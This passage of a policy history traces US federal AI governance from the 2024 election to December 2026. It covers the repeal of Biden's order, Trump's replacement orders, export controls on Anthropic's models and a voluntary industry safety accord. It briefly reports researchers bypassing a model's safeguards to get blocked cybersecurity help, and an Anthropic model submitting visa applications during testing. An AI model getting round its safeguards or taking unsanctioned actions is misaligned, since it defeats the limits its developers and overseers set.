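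The campaign grew as the election approached. On 21 October the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the technology trade association ITI (2024) sent Congress a second letter with more than 60 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, the military contractors Palantir and Lockheed Martin, and the political arm of Hendrycks's centre. The signatories wanted Congress to act before the end of the year and to fund an institute focused on research and on testing AI systems before deployment. They warned that other countries might otherwise "write the rules for this powerful technology".

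Google, Meta and Amazon supported the institute while belonging to NetChoice, which welcomed the order's repeal. These positions are compatible because the institute set voluntary standards and could not fine a company or delay a product, while the order required disclosure. Neither the October signatories nor TechNet, the trade association that had long attacked the order, asked the government to keep the reporting requirement.

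After the election, trade groups presented their requests as help for Trump's agenda. BSA, which represents OpenAI, Microsoft and other software companies, asked him to review rules that might be "unnecessarily impeding AI adoption", according to *Trump lobbied to scrutinize AI rules* (Chalfant, 2024). But BSA also wanted him to expand a research programme begun under Biden and to back a national law requiring developers to manage the risks of high-risk systems. *BSA Offers AI Policy Priorities for Trump Administration* (Weber, 2024) reports that it also asked for an "update" to the guidance on agencies' use of AI, so that agencies could more easily adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

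On 18 December, TechNet (2024) wrote to David Sacks, Trump's chosen adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. It praised Trump's own 2019 order on AI but did not mention the Biden order. It also recommended "permanently establishing a U.S. AI safety institute or similar non-regulatory entity". TechNet was more worried about the states, where it had tracked over 482 AI bills in 2024. It wanted a federal law to override state rules, which repealing an executive order could not do.

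### The House Judiciary Republicans' report

On the day TechNet argued for a permanent institute, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, an interim report that treated federal AI safety work as a threat to free speech. They argued that the Biden administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech. They cited federal funding for AI tools that detect misinformation, and official documents, including the Biden order, that urged developers to advance equity and reduce harmful or biased outputs.

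This was a more developed argument for Trump's complaint in Iowa than his claim about Mayorkas. People increasingly get information from chatbots, so officials who influence what a model will write can influence what its users read. They may not need formal power, because a company that depends on government contracts or fears regulation may treat a request as an instruction. The order's broad definition of red-teaming best supports this concern, because a developer that had to report discriminatory outputs to the government might train its model to avoid controversial subjects.

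But documents describing what officials wanted do not show that any company changed a model's political answers in response. The order gave no agency the power to demand such a change, and much of its civil rights section concerned decisions about jobs, housing and benefits, where testing for racial bias restricts nobody's speech. The grants are weak evidence against the order in particular, because agencies had funded research on detecting misinformation before Biden signed it and repealing it would not have stopped that funding.

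The companies supposedly under pressure were also asking Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, which suggests they did not see it as a censor. Their users may still have had reason to see it as one, because they have their own interest in what a model will discuss and had no part in those negotiations.

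## The repeal in January 2025 and what followed

Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he signed Executive Order 14148 at an arena in Washington. It revoked more than sixty of Biden's executive orders. The AI order is listed in paragraph (ggg), according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database. Trump's main targets were diversity programmes, environmental rules and border policy, and he gave no separate reason for including AI.

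Executive Order 14148 required officials, in general terms, to review agency actions under the cancelled orders. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a review for AI alone. Three White House advisers had to examine all agency actions taken under the Biden order and identify any that conflicted with the new administration's policy. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where a change would take time, officials had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

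Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave the White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Trump later confused the two orders. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which he signed in December, says that Executive Order 14179 revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry", but Executive Order 14148 had already done that. "Paralyze" also greatly exaggerates the effect of a disclosure requirement.

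### Human flourishing without free speech

The platform's AI clause had promised AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. Executive Order 14179 leaves out free speech and commits the United States to "global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Neither text defines flourishing, which was a foundation for AI development in the platform but in the order is one of three benefits that Trump expected from dominance.

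The order comes closest to addressing free speech when it calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This resembles the platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" more than its promise of free speech. Freedom from bias and free speech can also conflict. Free speech limits what a government may do to a speaker, but someone has to judge whether a model's answers are biased. If federal officials do the judging, a policy against bias can itself put pressure on speech.

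Trump was still concerned with censorship. On 20 January he signed a separate order against federal censorship, mainly about officials' pressure on online platforms.

### What happened to the Biden order's provisions

| Provision | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement | Ended with the order | 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce Department rule on regular reports | Still only a proposal when Trump revoked the order | Proposed September 2024 |
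| AI Safety Institute | Survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | New name in June 2025 |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | The Office of Management and Budget replaced it | April 2025 |
| Health nondiscrimination rule | Already final, so the revocation did not remove it | Duties on AI tools began in May 2025 |
| Completed reports, guidelines and hiring | Revocation could not undo the work, but agencies could withdraw documents after the review | From January 2025 |
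| Biden's separate order on AI data centres | Trump kept it at first, then revoked it | 23 July 2025 |

The repeal's largest direct effect was to end the government's standing requirement that developers report their training plans, security measures and red-team results. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have made the largest developers report every quarter, but the rule depended on the repealed order.

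The new guidance for agencies kept parts of Biden's approach. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, test "high-impact" systems before use, and keep people overseeing them. But the Office of Management and Budget dropped the earlier memorandum's separate requirement to look for and reduce discrimination. David Brody's warning that agencies would be "flying blind" was therefore partly right, because they had less explicit instruction to check whether a risky system treated people unfairly, though they still had to check whether it worked.

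When the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the institute's name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. By mid-2026 the institute was still evaluating advanced models under agreements with their developers, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It lacked adequate funding, a confirmed director and the authority to restrict a model.

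Biden signed the data-centre order on 14 January 2025, six months after the platform was adopted, so the pledge did not cover it. Trump left it out of the mass revocation and replaced it in July with his own data-centre order.

### Which predictions held

Heather West correctly predicted that the AI Safety Institute's work would continue, and Divyansh Kaushik correctly predicted that revocation would not remove final rules. The trade association source who expected little effect beyond the reporting requirement was mostly right about 2025, but did not anticipate the change in agencies' duties on discrimination.

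Mintz predicted that Trump might keep the national security provisions of Biden's order, but he revoked the whole order in January 2025. Executive Order 14179 did not replace the reports on dangerous capabilities that Biden's order had required. Mintz also expected Trump to issue his own order relying on industry self-regulation, and this prediction looked more accurate by mid-2026.

It is harder to judge whether voluntary commitments could make up for the lost reports, as TIME suggested. Developers continued to give the government access to models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had a testing agreement with the department, so voluntary cooperation did not always give officials what they wanted.

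### What Trump put in its place in 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan, which contained more than 90 recommendations, on 23 July 2025. The plan returned to free speech in a section on protecting "Free Speech and American Values", which recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. It also recommended that CAISI evaluate advanced models for national security risks, which was similar to the institute's work under Biden.

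On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. A government can reasonably want accurate tools for its own staff, and the order did not regulate what companies sold to anyone else. The free-speech objection is that few companies will build one model for the government and another for the public, so a purchasing rule can influence what everyone reads. House Judiciary Republicans had made much the same argument about Biden's officials seven months earlier. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, cites the order as evidence that the administration wanted to influence AI systems' answers.

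In his December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' federal funding. The order was closer than the repeal to what TechNet had asked for, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and states kept passing AI laws.

### The order Trump would not sign, and the one he did

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House then prepared an order on government review of such models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the text and had reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry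 leaders. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump said, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a narrower version of the draft. It shortened the proposed review from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

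The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days would therefore come before the partners' limited early access, not necessarily right before a public release.

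Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of what a model can do, rather than a published compute threshold like Biden's. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the order's threshold. This partly answers Ben Horowitz's objection to regulating "math", because the test measures dangerous abilities directly. But because the threshold is secret, a company has to ask whether its model exceeds it.

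The new order is also narrower. The reports under Biden's order covered cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control, while the NSA's threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold.

Biden's order required companies to submit reports, while Trump's invites them to take part and does not invoke the Defense Production Act or any similar law. Trump's request is more intrusive in one way, because officials would get access to the model itself and not just the company's account of its tests.

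Neither order gave the government power to stop a release. Trump's is more explicit about this, since section 3(c) says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law and policy journal Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified test is a stronger basis for a future mandatory system than anything in the Biden order. That is plausible for cyber risks, but not for the dangers the test leaves out.

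### Export controls and a delayed release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from the company's newest models, the public Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

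Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the controls were necessary. An anonymous White House official called them "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government published no evidence of a specific threat, so outsiders could not settle the question.

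Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic had thus accepted reporting duties in a private settlement, without the published definitions and thresholds of the Biden order.

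On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

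### Whether the review amounts to licensing

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some details leaked, including an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers in early October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

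By then several critics were calling the system a licensing regime. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had made the argument on 26 June, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Conner developed it in August for the Center for American Progress, arguing that a request is voluntary "in name only" once the government has punished one company for not cooperating, because every other company can see the consequences of refusing. He noted that Trump had campaigned on repealing the Biden order, whose rules for AI and cloud companies were minor compared with what Trump had now assembled.

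The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) returned to the subject on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*. It remained unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether a participating company could also share its models with foreign governments.

Conner's description fits June 2026 well, when two leading developers could not offer their newest models to the public until officials were satisfied. It may not describe a lasting system. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control powers that existed before Executive Order 14409, and OpenAI agreed to its delay. A licensing system would normally have criteria, a procedure and a way to appeal, but no published rule provided any of these. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the government's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, which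 is closer to the known facts. This may be worse for developers than licensing, because they cannot know what would satisfy the government.

Critics also revived the argument about censorship, this time against Trump. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions that might restrict speech. Conner feared secret demands about what models may output. Neither gave an example of such a demand, but this power over release is more direct than any the Biden order gave officials.

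### Autumn 2026

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Vice President JD Vance presented it as working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no enforcement mechanism, and he still opposed federal AI legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

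Two weeks later, Trump's new AI task force went further and told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their systems, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Less than two years after Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, his officials were again telling developers to report on their models, this time about incidents rather than training plans.

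On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord. Each company would form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Biden order did not require an outside audit. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
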